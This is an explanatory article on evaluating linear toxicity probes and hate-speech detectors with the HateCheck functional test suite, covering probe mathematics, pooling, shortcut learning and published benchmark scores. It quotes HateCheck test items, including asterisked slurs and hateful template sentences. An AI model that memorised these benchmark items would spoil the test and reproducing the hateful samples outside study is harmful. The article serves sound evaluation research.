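# Testing toxicity probes with functional test suites for hate speech

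## Toxicity probes, classifier heads and functional tests

A toxicity probe is a small linear classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and returns a score for how toxic a text is. A functional test suite for hate speech is a hand-built collection of short sentences, sorted by type, in which harmless sentences share words with hateful ones. The main English suite is HateCheck, which has 29 tests and 3,728 sentences. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues introduced it in *HATECHECK* (2020) and ran it on fine-tuned classifiers and commercial moderation services. Nobody appears to have published HateCheck scores by category for a linear probe, so we can only infer whether probes make the same mistakes as those systems from related tasks and the mathematics of the probe.

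Three sentences with one slur show the difficulty (the asterisk replaces the first vowel, as in HateCheck's own paper):

- "You are just a f\*g to me."
- "He called my brother a f\*g, and that is a disgusting thing to say."
- "I'm a f\*g and proud of it, and so is my husband."

The first sentence is an insult. The second quotes an insult in order to denounce it, which makes it counter-speech. In the third, the speaker uses a slur for their own group without hostility, which makes it a reclaimed slur. Only the first is hateful, but a list of slurs would flag all three. To classify them correctly, a detector needs information about who is speaking, whom they are speaking about, and whether they are using the word or only mentioning it. The third sentence states that the speaker is gay, but many real reclaimed uses don't include such information, and then the text alone may not be enough to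 determine the label.

### Hate speech and toxicity

Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. They count race, religion, disability, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation among the protected characteristics. Toxicity is broader and covers any rude or abusive language. The usual wording comes from Perspective, Google Jigsaw's scoring service. The documentation for the forum software Discourse describes Perspective's standard model as one for "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comments. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) defines toxic text as text that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

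In practice, neither toxicity nor hate speech is a subset of the other. "You make me sick", said to one person for reasons unrelated to any group, is toxic but not hate speech. A sentence saying that a group belongs in a zoo is hate speech even though it contains no rude words.

Researchers have mostly trained their probes on toxicity labels. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used 561,808 comments from a Jigsaw dataset, each marked toxic or non-toxic. Waldis and colleagues used Perspective API scores as the target. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) took its labels from another toxicity classifier and counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic. In the last two cases the probe learns to imitate an existing detector, so the detector's errors about slurs become part of the training target. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues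 (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call Perspective the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. The service will run only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

How much a detector can rely on single words also depends on the label it predicts. Waldis and colleagues used Perspective to score each text and each of its words alone, then subtracted the text's score from that of its most toxic word. The average difference was positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit language, and around zero or below for insults, threats and identity attacks. So identity attack, the attribute nearest to hate speech, depends more on context than the general toxicity label that probes are usually given. Since Perspective supplied every score, the result may be due to how Perspective scores text as much as to the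 language itself.

### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately, and the layer adds the results to the existing vector. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation. GPT2-medium, the model Lee and colleagues studied, has 24 layers, and each activation has 1,024 numbers.

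In models that generate text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at "f\*g" in the second example can therefore carry information about "He called my brother a", but not about the denunciation that follows.

A logistic probe multiplies an activation h by a weight vector w of the same length, adds an offset b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

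p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training chooses w and b so that p is high for texts labelled toxic and low for the rest. The probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when w·h + b is above zero. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that moving the activation at right angles to w does not change the score. This matters for contrast pairs, which match a hateful sentence with a harmless one that differs as little as possible in wording. If their activations are h₁ and h₂, their scores before the sigmoid differ by w·(h₁ − h₂). A model may clearly encode the difference between an insult and a quotation of it, but a probe will still miss that difference if it is at right angles to w.

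There is a simpler way to get w, which is to subtract the mean activation of the harmless texts from the mean activation of the toxic ones:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that this difference-of-means direction ignores how much texts vary within each class, and they compare it with directions that correct for that variation. The full correction is the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance of the activations. It gives less weight to directions along which texts of the same class differ a lot.

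An invented example shows how a difference-of-means probe can end up detecting slurs instead of hostility. Suppose that 80% of the toxic training texts and 1% of the harmless ones contain a slur. The activations contain a vector u whenever a slur is present and a vector v whenever the text is hostile. The two vectors are at right angles, and u is twice as long as v. The difference of means is then 0.79u + v. If v has length 1, a text gets 3.16 points for containing a slur and 1 point for being hostile, and the midpoint between the two class averages is 1.78. Every text with a slur scores above the midpoint, including quotations and reclaimed uses, and every hostile text without a slur scores below it. The probe therefore detects only slurs, even though the direction v would have sorted every text correctly. A correction for within-class variation would recover v here, because the presence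 of slurs varies within each class and hostility doesn't. If u and v were equally long, even the uncorrected probe would sort every text correctly, though only by a small margin. Real activations are much messier, so the example only shows that such a failure is possible.

### Pooling

A text has one activation per token, and the probe has to return one score per text. The rule that bridges this gap is pooling. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, give the common versions, which for a text of S tokens (leaving out the offset) are:

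- mean: the average of w·h over all S tokens
- maximum: the highest value of w·h at any token
- last token: w·h at token S only

If the slur in a nine-token sentence scores +6 and every other token scores −0.5, the mean is about +0.22, just above the threshold of zero, so the probe flags the sentence. In a twenty-token sentence with the same scores, the mean falls to about −0.18 and the probe does not flag it. The maximum is +6 in both sentences. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words, so mean pooling dilutes a slur much less in them than it would in a long forum post.

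With maximum pooling, the words after a quoted slur cannot lower the probe's score, because attention only reaches backwards and the score at the slur stays fixed. If such a probe flags "He called my brother a f\*g", it must also flag every sentence that begins that way, whatever the rest of it says. With mean or last-token pooling, later words can lower the score.

The guarantee holds only when the maximum is taken over token scores. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) instead take the maximum of each activation dimension across tokens before applying w. Later words can then lower the final score by raising values that have negative weights in w.

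The best pooling rule seems to depend on the task. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes were consistently poor at recognising high-stakes conversations, while mean pooling did well. Sadeghi and Becker got better separation from the last token than from maximum pooling for truthfulness and sentiment. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* reports that the last token did better on environmental content and maximum pooling did better on social and governance content. None of these tasks is hate speech detection, so the results give no strong reason to prefer one rule in advance. They suggest, however, that a probe's HateCheck score means little unless the pooling rule is reported with it.

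### Probe, head and lexical baseline

People confuse three kinds of detector because all three can end in the same linear formula. They differ in what training can change.

| Detector | What the linear formula receives | What training changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations of a language model | w and b | All of the language model's weights |
| Classifier head | Activations of a language model | w, b and the layers beneath | Only the architecture |
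| Lexical baseline | Counts of words or letter sequences | One weight per word or sequence, and b | The counting rule, which ignores meaning |

Probes were first used to analyze models. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this framework, in which a researcher trains a classifier on a model's representations to find out whether they contain some property, such as a part of speech. A toxicity probe is the same kind of classifier used for moderation, where individual mistakes matter in their own right. Because the model is frozen, training the probe can only pick a direction among the features the model already computes.

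A classifier head is trained together with the model beneath it. McKenzie and colleagues made their fine-tuned comparison models by replacing the language model's output layer with a linear head and training the whole model. The two BERT classifiers in the HateCheck paper are also fine-tuned. BERT is an older language model whose attention runs in both directions, so the argument about maximum pooling, which assumes attention only runs backward, doesn't apply to it. Fine-tuning can create a new feature for quotation if it helps on the training data, but it can also damage useful features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) found that full fine-tuning beat linear probing by 2% on familiar data and lost to it by 7% on shifted data, averaged over ten image datasets. That paper calls the last linear layer a "head" in both procedures, a usage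 that often leads people to confuse probes with classifier heads.

A lexical baseline uses no language model. Tsatsos used logistic regression on word counts, with rare words weighted up, and also on sequences of three to five characters. With single words as input, the slur adds the same weight wherever it occurs, so any difference in score between the three example sentences has to come from the other words. "Disgusting" in the counter-speech sentence probably pushes the score the wrong way, toward hateful. If a probe scores no better than word counts on a test set, that result is no evidence that the probe uses anything beyond words. It doesn't prove that the probe uses only words, since two detectors can reach equal scores in different ways. The comparison also depends on the test set. In Tsatsos's study of harmful requests, the probes beat the baseline by more on prompts built so that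 both classes share alarming words than they did for some of the models on a second prompt set.

### Why held-out accuracy can hide a shortcut

The standard way to evaluate a classifier is to train it on part of a labelled dataset and measure its accuracy on the rest. Both parts have the same patterns of word use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The slur-detection shortcut labels a text by whether it contains a slur, regardless of how the text uses it.

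Suppose a held-out set of 1,000 texts, 100 of them toxic, has the invented frequencies used earlier, with slurs in 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. A rule that flags every text containing a slur classifies 80 toxic and 891 harmless texts correctly, an accuracy of 97.1%. Its AUROC, the chance that a random toxic text scores above a random harmless one (ties count half), is about 0.9. Yet the rule misclassifies all nine harmless texts that contain a slur. These errors barely lower the accuracy because the nine texts make up only 0.9% of the set.

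*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests. Their accuracy was above 98% on held-out data from the same sources, and a simple word-count classifier came close in most cases. On other collections of malicious requests, the probes often missed most of them. These results apply only partly to toxicity, because Wang and colleagues took their harmless and malicious texts from different datasets, so the style of the source could reveal the label, whereas a corpus like Jigsaw's draws both classes from one collection of comments.

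Functional tests address this problem by putting the rare cases in their own test sets. A functional test is a set of short sentences that share one expected label and check one specific ability, such as recognising that a reclaimed slur is harmless. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs against specified inputs without looking inside it. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Beyond Accuracy* with a method called CheckList, arguing that held-out accuracy often overestimates performance. On a test made up of the nine texts above, the slur rule would score 0%. HateCheck's two BERT classifiers had held-out F1 scores of about 70 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number) but labelled only 33% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs correctly. The F1 scores were modest, and they did not show which kinds of text the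 classifiers got wrong.

Functional tests need only a detector's output, so the same sentences can be used to test a probe, a classifier head and a lexical baseline. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) argues that a probe's training data should also contain test cases for corner cases, as software test suites do. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, since Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of one particular weakness. Every sentence in a functional test has the same correct label, so a detector that never flags anything passes all the harmless tests. Results on those tests are therefore informative only when compared with the detector's results on hateful sentences that use the same words.

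## How HateCheck pairs hateful and harmless sentences

Röttger and colleagues wrote HateCheck's harmless sentences as contrasts to hateful ones, pairing "I love immigrants" with "I hate immigrants", for example. Researchers can use these pairs to check whether a detector responds to a sentence's meaning or only to the words in it.

### From interviews to 3,728 sentences

The list of abilities to test came partly from earlier research, including error analyses showing that detectors misclassify phrases such as "I don't hate trans people". The rest came from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs, most of which monitor and report online hate. Few had a technical background, but they knew from experience what moderation systems get wrong, and the researchers turned their recurring complaints into candidate tests. Counter-speech came up most often. One interviewee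 said that when people are "quoting someone, calling that person out", the system picks up the quotation.

This produced 59 candidates, which the researchers cut to 29 using two criteria. First, the label had to be clear from a single English text, which ruled out anything that depends on an image or an earlier message. Second, people had to broadly agree about what counts as hateful. The researchers excluded humour on this second criterion ("it's a value judgment thing", as one interviewee put it). HateCheck therefore contains only sentences with a clear answer, so a high score doesn't measure how well a detector handles disputed ones.

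Eighteen of HateCheck's 29 tests cover hateful content, including insults, threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question or an opinion, and hate with deliberate misspellings. The other eleven cover harmless content that resembles it. The tests are numbered F1 to F29 and have little overlap, so that a failure points to one kind of expression. For example, slurs and swearing have separate tests.

Most sentences come from templates. The template "I hate [IDENTITY]." yields seven sentences, one each for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Other templates have a slot for a slur, which the researchers filled with two or three slurs per group, mostly those that users of Hatebase, a crowd-sourced lexicon, had logged most often. The 460 templates gave 3,495 sentences, and the researchers wrote another 406 individually.

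Ten trained annotators then checked the 3,901 sentences, with five assigned to each. Their agreement was 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For 22 sentences, fewer than four of the five confirmed the intended label. The researchers removed these and every other sentence from the same templates, because dropping single sentences would have left some groups with fewer sentences than others. This removed 173 sentences and left 3,728, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not.

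Total accuracy on HateCheck is a poor measure of a detector's quality because 68.8% of the test cases are hateful, so a detector that flags everything scores 68.8%. In the paper, only Perspective beat that score, with 76.6%. The two BERT classifiers scored 63.2% and 60.2%.

### What a pair can show

Take the sentences "All [group] deserve to die" and "No [group] deserves to die". A detector that responds only to the death wish and the name of the group gives both the same verdict. If it flags them, it is right about the first and wrong about the second. If it flags neither, it is wrong about the first and right about the second. Either way it gets exactly one of the two right, so over many such pairs its accuracy on the hateful sentences (A_h) and its accuracy on the harmless ones (A_n) must add up to 100%:

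A_h + A_n = 100%, so balanced pair accuracy = (A_h + A_n) / 2 = 50%

The threshold doesn't matter here. A stricter threshold moves errors from the harmless sentences to the hateful ones and leaves the sum alone. More generally, if a detector flags a share H of the hateful sentences and a share F of their harmless partners, then

balanced pair accuracy = 50% + (H − F) / 2

A detector can only get above 50% by flagging hateful sentences more often than their harmless partners. Flagging everything, flagging nothing and flipping a coin all give 50%.

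A score of 50% alone does not identify a shortcut, because a coin flip also scores about 50%. The coin gets both sentences right in about a quarter of the pairs and both wrong in another quarter. A detector that ignores the difference between the sentences gets exactly one right in every pair. Counting the pairs in which both verdicts are correct therefore helps tell the two apart, since the share should be 0% for a pure shortcut and about 25% for guessing.

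A detector can also score 50% even though it distinguishes the two sentences in each pair. If a probe gives the hateful sentence +4.0 and its partner +1.5, both scores are above the threshold of zero, so the probe flags both sentences despite ranking them correctly. For a probe, one should also count how often the hateful sentence gets the higher score, that is, how often w·(h₁ − h₂) is positive. The offset b cancels out of that difference, so a badly placed threshold does not affect the count.

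### The scores of 2021

Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model on 24,783 tweets labelled by Davidson and colleagues and another on 99,996 tweets labelled by Founta and colleagues. Only 5.8% of the tweets in the first dataset and 5.0% in the second were hateful. Röttger and colleagues counted all the others as non-hateful, including those labelled "offensive" or "abusive".

HateCheck used Perspective's "identity attack" score and flagged anything above 50%. SiftNinja, a moderation service from the company Two Hat, grades hate as mild, bad or severe, and HateCheck counted all three as hateful. It tested both services in December 2020 and January 2021, so the figures describe old versions.

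Accuracy on the tests that matter most for slurs, swearing, negation and counter-speech was as follows, in per cent:

| Test | Correct label | Sentences | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F7 Hate with a slur | hateful | 144 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| F8 Harmless homonyms of slurs | non-hateful | 30 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 33.3 |
| F9 Reclaimed slurs | non-hateful | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
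| F10 Hate with swearing | hateful | 140 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| F11 Harmless swearing | non-hateful | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| F14 Hate by negating something positive | hateful | 140 | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| F15 Negated hate | non-hateful | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| F20 Counter-speech that quotes hate | non-hateful | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| F21 Counter-speech that refers to hate | non-hateful | 141 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |

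An example of F14 is "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter", and an example of F15 is "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die".

The paper does not report balanced pair accuracy, but it can be calculated from these figures. The counter-speech tests, F20 and F21, have no partner tests. The paper's example for F20 quotes "[IDENTITY] are scum", which is also its example for F3 (dehumanisation). Its example for F21 objects to calling a group disgusting, a description that matches an example for F2 (very negative descriptions). F3 and F2 therefore serve as rough partners for F20 and F21, respectively.

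| Tests compared | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing (F10/F11) | 91 | 86 | 99 | 51 |
| Slurs and homonyms (F7/F8) | 64 | 56 | 65 | 42 |
| Slurs and reclaimed slurs (F7/F9) | 50 | 37 | 47 | 34 |
| Negation (F14/F15) | 49 | 36 | 50 | 50 |
| Quoted hate (F3/F20) | 59 | 57 | 57 | 45 |
| Reference to hate (F2/F21) | 59 | 57 | 57 | 40 |

Three of the four detectors separated hateful swearing from harmless swearing very well, so they did not treat every rude word as hate. None of the detectors scored above 50% on reclaimed slurs or negation, and they did only a little better on counter-speech. Perspective flagged 98.6% of the dehumanising sentences, but it also flagged 84.4% of the sentences that quote hate to denounce it.

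SiftNinja comes close to the detector that passes harmless tests by never flagging anything. Its 96.2% on negated hate is by far the best of the four, but it doesn't show that SiftNinja can handle negation, because it flagged just 3.8% of the sentences in that test and 2.9% of the hateful sentences in F14. Perspective flagged nearly everything, with 96.2% and 96.4% on the same two tests. Their scores on negated hate differ by 92 points, yet both have a balanced pair accuracy of about 50%. An overly strict threshold doesn't explain SiftNinja's results, since the researchers already counted its mildest grade as hateful.

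Röttger and colleagues conclude that all four detectors rely to some extent on simple keyword rules, such as treating every slur as hateful. They are more cautious about the cause, which could be the training data or the model's design. The two BERT classifiers have the same design but scored differently, so the training data must account for at least some of the errors.

### Why whole tests are imperfect pairs

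The percentages above compare two whole tests whose sentences do not match one to one. Because of this, even a detector that only looks up words can get a result far from 50%.

HateCheck's list of hateful slurs has 18 entries, while F9 uses only five reclaimed slurs. Four of those five (b\*tch, f\*g, f\*ggot and q\*eer) are also on the hateful list. The fifth, n\*gga, is not on it and accounts for 19 of F9's 81 sentences. Suppose each of the 18 hateful slurs fills the same eight templates, which would give F7's 144 sentences. A word list of the 14 hateful slurs that F9 never uses would then catch 78% of F7 and flag nothing in F9. Its balanced pair accuracy would be 89%, even though it cannot detect whether a slur is reclaimed. A list of only the five reclaimed slurs would score 22% on F7 and 0% on F9, for a balanced pair accuracy of 11%.

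The real detectors behaved a bit like such lists. SiftNinja misclassified every reclaimed use of four of the slurs and got every use of b\*tch right. The BERT classifier trained on Davidson's tweets got all uses of b\*tch and 89.5% of the uses of n\*gga right, but misclassified every use of the other three. Davidson and colleagues had collected the tweets by searching Twitter for words from a hate lexicon, and 77% of them are labelled "offensive", which counts as non-hateful here. The classifier may have learned from them that some slurs usually go with a non-hateful label. If so, it could classify those slurs correctly without being any better at recognising reclamation.

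A fair comparison on a probe uses only the four slurs that occur in both tests, which leaves 62 reclaimed uses and, on the same assumption about the templates, 32 hateful ones. A detector that uses only the slur can still score above or below 50% if the four slurs appear in different proportions in the two tests, so calculating the figure for each slur and averaging the results is better still.

Negation has a similar problem. "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" (F15) is closer to a threat than to "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter" (F14), so F6, which covers threats phrased as what ought to happen, is arguably a better partner for F15. When F15 is paired with F6 instead, the BERT classifier trained on Founta's tweets goes from 36% to 48%, and the other three classifiers stay between 49% and 52%. The 36% was therefore mostly a result of comparing different words, not a sign that the classifier had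 learned negation backwards.

### Links between single sentences

HateCheck's published data contain most of the information needed to pair sentences properly. According to the researchers' dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, a harmless sentence can carry the ID of the hateful sentence it contrasts with, so the two have different correct labels. A hateful sentence can also carry the ID of the simpler hateful sentence from which the researchers made it, in which case both have the same correct label. For example, in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a sentence containing a slur with a digit in place of one vowel is linked to an earlier hateful case.

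Some harmless sentences have no single partner. In another copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, "My headphones are scum", from the test for abuse of objects (F22), is linked only to a hateful template. That template produces one hateful sentence for each of the seven groups, and the headphones sentence contrasts with all of them.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found 2,046 sentence-level pairs through these links. The label changes in 600 of them and stays the same in 1,446. Since each harmless sentence links to at most one hateful sentence, about half of HateCheck's 1,165 harmless sentences can be paired with a hateful one this way. For the rest, a researcher has to use the template links or find a match by hand.

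Wang and Song gave the suite to four commercial language models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) and asked each for a label, a confidence score and a short reason. For each model, the average of its accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on non-hateful ones was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with about 69% for Perspective in 2020. MiniMax had the most trouble with quoted hate, where it got 27 of 173 sentences wrong. Perspective had got about 146 of the same 173 wrong. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so its sentences and labels may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores.

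This is indirectly encouraging for probes. A model that answers correctly must at some point compute the difference between quoting hate and expressing it. But it may do so only because it was instructed to, and its activations on a sentence given without the instruction may not contain the distinction in a form that a linear probe can read.

The study also found that counting fully correct pairs gave almost no information beyond the two separate accuracies. The share of pairs with both sentences right was always within 0.8 percentage points of the product of the two accuracies, which is the share expected if errors were independent. This is unsurprising for such accurate detectors. If a model is 96% accurate on both the hateful and the harmless sentences, the share of fully correct pairs must be between 92% and 96%, and the product is 92.2%. The possible range is much wider for a weak detector.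 With 85% accuracy on the hateful sentences and 15% on the harmless ones, independent errors would give about 13% fully correct pairs, while a detector relying purely on a shortcut would get none. The count may well be useful for a toxicity probe, even though it was redundant for these four models.

Wang and Song's main experiment used 421 templates that changed only the name of the group, so any difference between the seven groups has to come from the name. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but described the version about women as personal dislike of an individual. The gap was larger for the BERT classifier trained on Davidson's tweets, which had 34.9% accuracy on template sentences about women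 and 69% to 74% on those about each of the other groups.

HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding the definition to the prompt did not clearly reduce the gap. Adding it also made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants, because the definition includes national origin but not immigration.

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but much of this gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. In the templates shared by all groups, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. The shared templates are therefore better for comparing a probe's false alarms across groups.

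### Other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 sentences. Native speakers adapted the English sentences and did not have to translate them literally, since idioms and slurs rarely carry over between languages. Each language has 27 tests, except Mandarin, which has 25 because fewer of the spelling tests apply to its script. SEAHateCheck is a later suite for Southeast Asian languages.

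The multilingual suite drops the tests for slur homonyms and reclaimed slurs because most of its ten languages have no direct equivalents. It keeps the test for hateful slurs, so a detector can still pass that test by flagging slurs, but it no longer includes the tests where the same words are harmless. The suite is therefore less able than the English original to expose detectors that simply look for slurs.

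The other contrasts remain, and they gave much the same result as in English. The researchers tested XLM-T, a multilingual transformer that they fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Across the ten languages, its balanced pair accuracy works out at between 49% (Hindi) and 58% (Mandarin) for negation, and between 68.5% (Hindi) and 90.5% (German) for swearing. These figures again compare whole tests, but sentence-level pairs are possible here too, because the multilingual data on Hugging Face have the same link columns as the English data.

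### Limits of the suite

Some of HateCheck's non-hateful sentences are still toxic. A probe trained on toxicity labels should flag "You make me sick" and probably also "Artists are parasites to our society". These sentences come from tests F23 and F24, which have 127 sentences in total. Flagging them counts as an error in HateCheck, but it isn't evidence that the probe relies on a shortcut.

Wang and Song's four models had the same difficulty. They all misclassified the same 26 sentences, about ten times as many as we would expect if their errors were independent, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status. Kim (2025) relabelled HateCheck's sentences as hateful, offensive or clean, and these labels would suit a toxicity probe better.

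The number of sentences also makes the results look more precise than they are. F15 has 133 sentences, built from 19 templates with seven groups each. If a detector classifies all seven versions of one template differently, its score changes by about five points. Confidence intervals should therefore treat the template as the unit, as Wang and Song did in their comparison of groups. The sentences are all in English and short, and their length matters most for mean-pooled probes.

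HateCheck presents each sentence without any surrounding conversation. On a forum, "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting" would usually follow the post it objects to, and a moderator could read both. HateCheck leaves out any case whose label would depend on an earlier post.

HateCheck's sentences have no real speakers, so it cannot test reclaimed uses of slurs that depend on who the speaker is. The lead author, a researcher at a British university, wrote most of the sentences in three weeks in late 2020. The team asked acquaintances from the relevant groups whether the reclaimed uses were valid and realistic, and the acquaintances confirmed every one.

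## Quoted hate, counter-speech and negation

In 2021, the four detectors tested with HateCheck barely distinguished hateful statements from sentences that quote such statements to object to them, and they did no better with sentences that negate hateful statements. Both failures seem to come from reacting to hateful words, but a detector needs different information to classify each kind of sentence correctly. Language models have since improved more on negation than on quotation.

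### Use, mention and denial

A speaker uses a word when they say it to refer to what it stands for, as in "Bananas have a peel". A speaker mentions a word when they refer to a property of the word itself, such as its length ("'Bananas' has 7 letters") or who said it ("Dan said 'bananas'"). In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) take this definition from earlier work in computational linguistics and apply it to whole phrases. They focus on two kinds of mention, which are language attributed to someone else and words discussed as words.

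One hateful statement is enough to build a test sentence for each form:

| Form | Test sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Use | [Group] are scum. | hateful |
| Quotation | My neighbour said, "[Group] are scum." | unclear |
| Indirect report | My neighbour said that [group] are scum. | unclear |
| Denouncement that quotes | Anyone who says "[group] are scum" should apologise. | non-hateful |
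| Denouncement that refers | Nobody should call [group] scum. | non-hateful |
| Negated hate | [Group] are not scum. | non-hateful |

A quotation repeats someone's words, while an indirect report gives only the content, so "scum" in the third sentence may be the reporter's own word for something milder. The speaker's own view is unclear from either sentence, but both become hateful if the speaker adds "and he's right". Each HateCheck test case needs a label that is clear from the text alone, so the suite tests denouncements but not plain quotations or reports. A detector's score on F20 and F21 is therefore at best indirect evidence of how it would treat a news article that quotes hate without comment. Adding some endorsed quotations to the test set also makes sense, because a detector could pass F20 by treating quotation marks as a sign that a text is harmless.

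In negated hate such as "[Group] are not scum", the speaker uses "scum" in its ordinary meaning to deny that it describes the group. This is use rather than mention, so a detector that distinguished the two perfectly and flagged every use of hateful language would wrongly flag this sentence. The detector also has to identify what "not" applies to, and even that may not be enough, since "[Group] are not scum, they are worse" is still hateful.

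### Language models on use and mention

Gligorić and colleagues tested whether language models can distinguish use from mention, and whether failing to do so leads them to flag counter-speech. They paired hateful statements with replies written by experts to counter them, and did the same for misinformation, where some of the replies came from ordinary social media users. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words, so the wording matches much less closely than in HateCheck's pairs. An expert's reply also usually argues a point in a civil tone, and a detector can use that tone to separate the reply from the hateful statement without detecting the quotation.

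The published error rates for hate speech are all multiples of one ninetieth, so the main test probably used about 90 hateful statements and 90 replies. The researchers' average error rate is the same thing as 100% minus balanced pair accuracy, which gives the following results in per cent:

| Detector | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed | Balanced pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
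| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4 | 77.8 | 48.9 |
| Perspective (insult) | 4.4 | 61.1 | 67.2 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0 | 36.7 | 71.7 |
| Perspective (identity attack) | 21.1 | 33.3 | 72.8 |
| RoBERTa hate speech | 17.8 | 26.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.6 | 13.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1 | 22.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 20.0 | 85.6 |

The first five are classifiers trained for toxicity or hate speech, and the three GPT models were prompted. Perspective's identity attack score wrongly flagged 21% of these replies, compared with 84% of the HateCheck sentences that quote hate. The version of Perspective may have changed in between, but differences between the texts probably explain most of the gap. A HateCheck denouncement repeats a complete hateful statement and adds only a few words, while an expert reply typically repeats three or four words inside a longer argument.

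In a separate test, the researchers asked the GPT models directly whether each text used or mentioned hateful language. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies for use, more than twice the share it labelled hateful, so it often made this mistake and still correctly judged the reply not hateful. The researchers argue that mistaking mention for use causes models to flag replies wrongly, and their pooled data are consistent with this. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had taken for use and 4.5% of the others. But most of that evidence comes from misinformation. For hate speech alone, the rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Only GPT-3.5 Instruct, the weakest of the three models, showed a clear link on hate speech, with rates of 53.1% and 10.3%.

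GPT-4 seemed to do worse on replies with quotation marks, wrongly flagging 28.6% of them and 7.2% of those without. The researchers suggest that people quote especially harsh language verbatim because the marks distance them from the words. But the percentages fit 2 errors in 7 texts and 6 in 83, which is far too little data to support a conclusion.

The errors also varied by group. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 14.2% of the replies that defended Jewish people and 0.4% of those that defended migrants. It also caught 98.1% of the hate against Jewish people but only 53.6% of the hate against migrants. Balanced pair accuracy was therefore 92% for Jewish people and 77% for migrants. The model separated hate from counter-speech better for Jewish people, despite more false alarms, and was much more likely to flag text about them whether or not it was hateful.

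Explaining the distinction in the prompt helped a lot. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, a statement that mentioning hate to counter it isn't hateful, a few worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. Either the examples alone or the definition and statement alone removed about 40% of the false alarms. The relative changes fit a drop from 23 errors to 4, and with so few errors the exact percentages are uncertain, but GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by a similar amount.

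The prompt didn't change the models' weights, so GPT-4 could evidently already make most of these distinctions but didn't apply them to the question about hate until the prompt instructed it to. A toxicity probe usually uses activations from text with no instruction before it, and the model may not compute the distinction under those conditions. A researcher could check this by putting the definition before each text and training a second probe on the resulting activations.

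### Negated hate became easier than quoted hate

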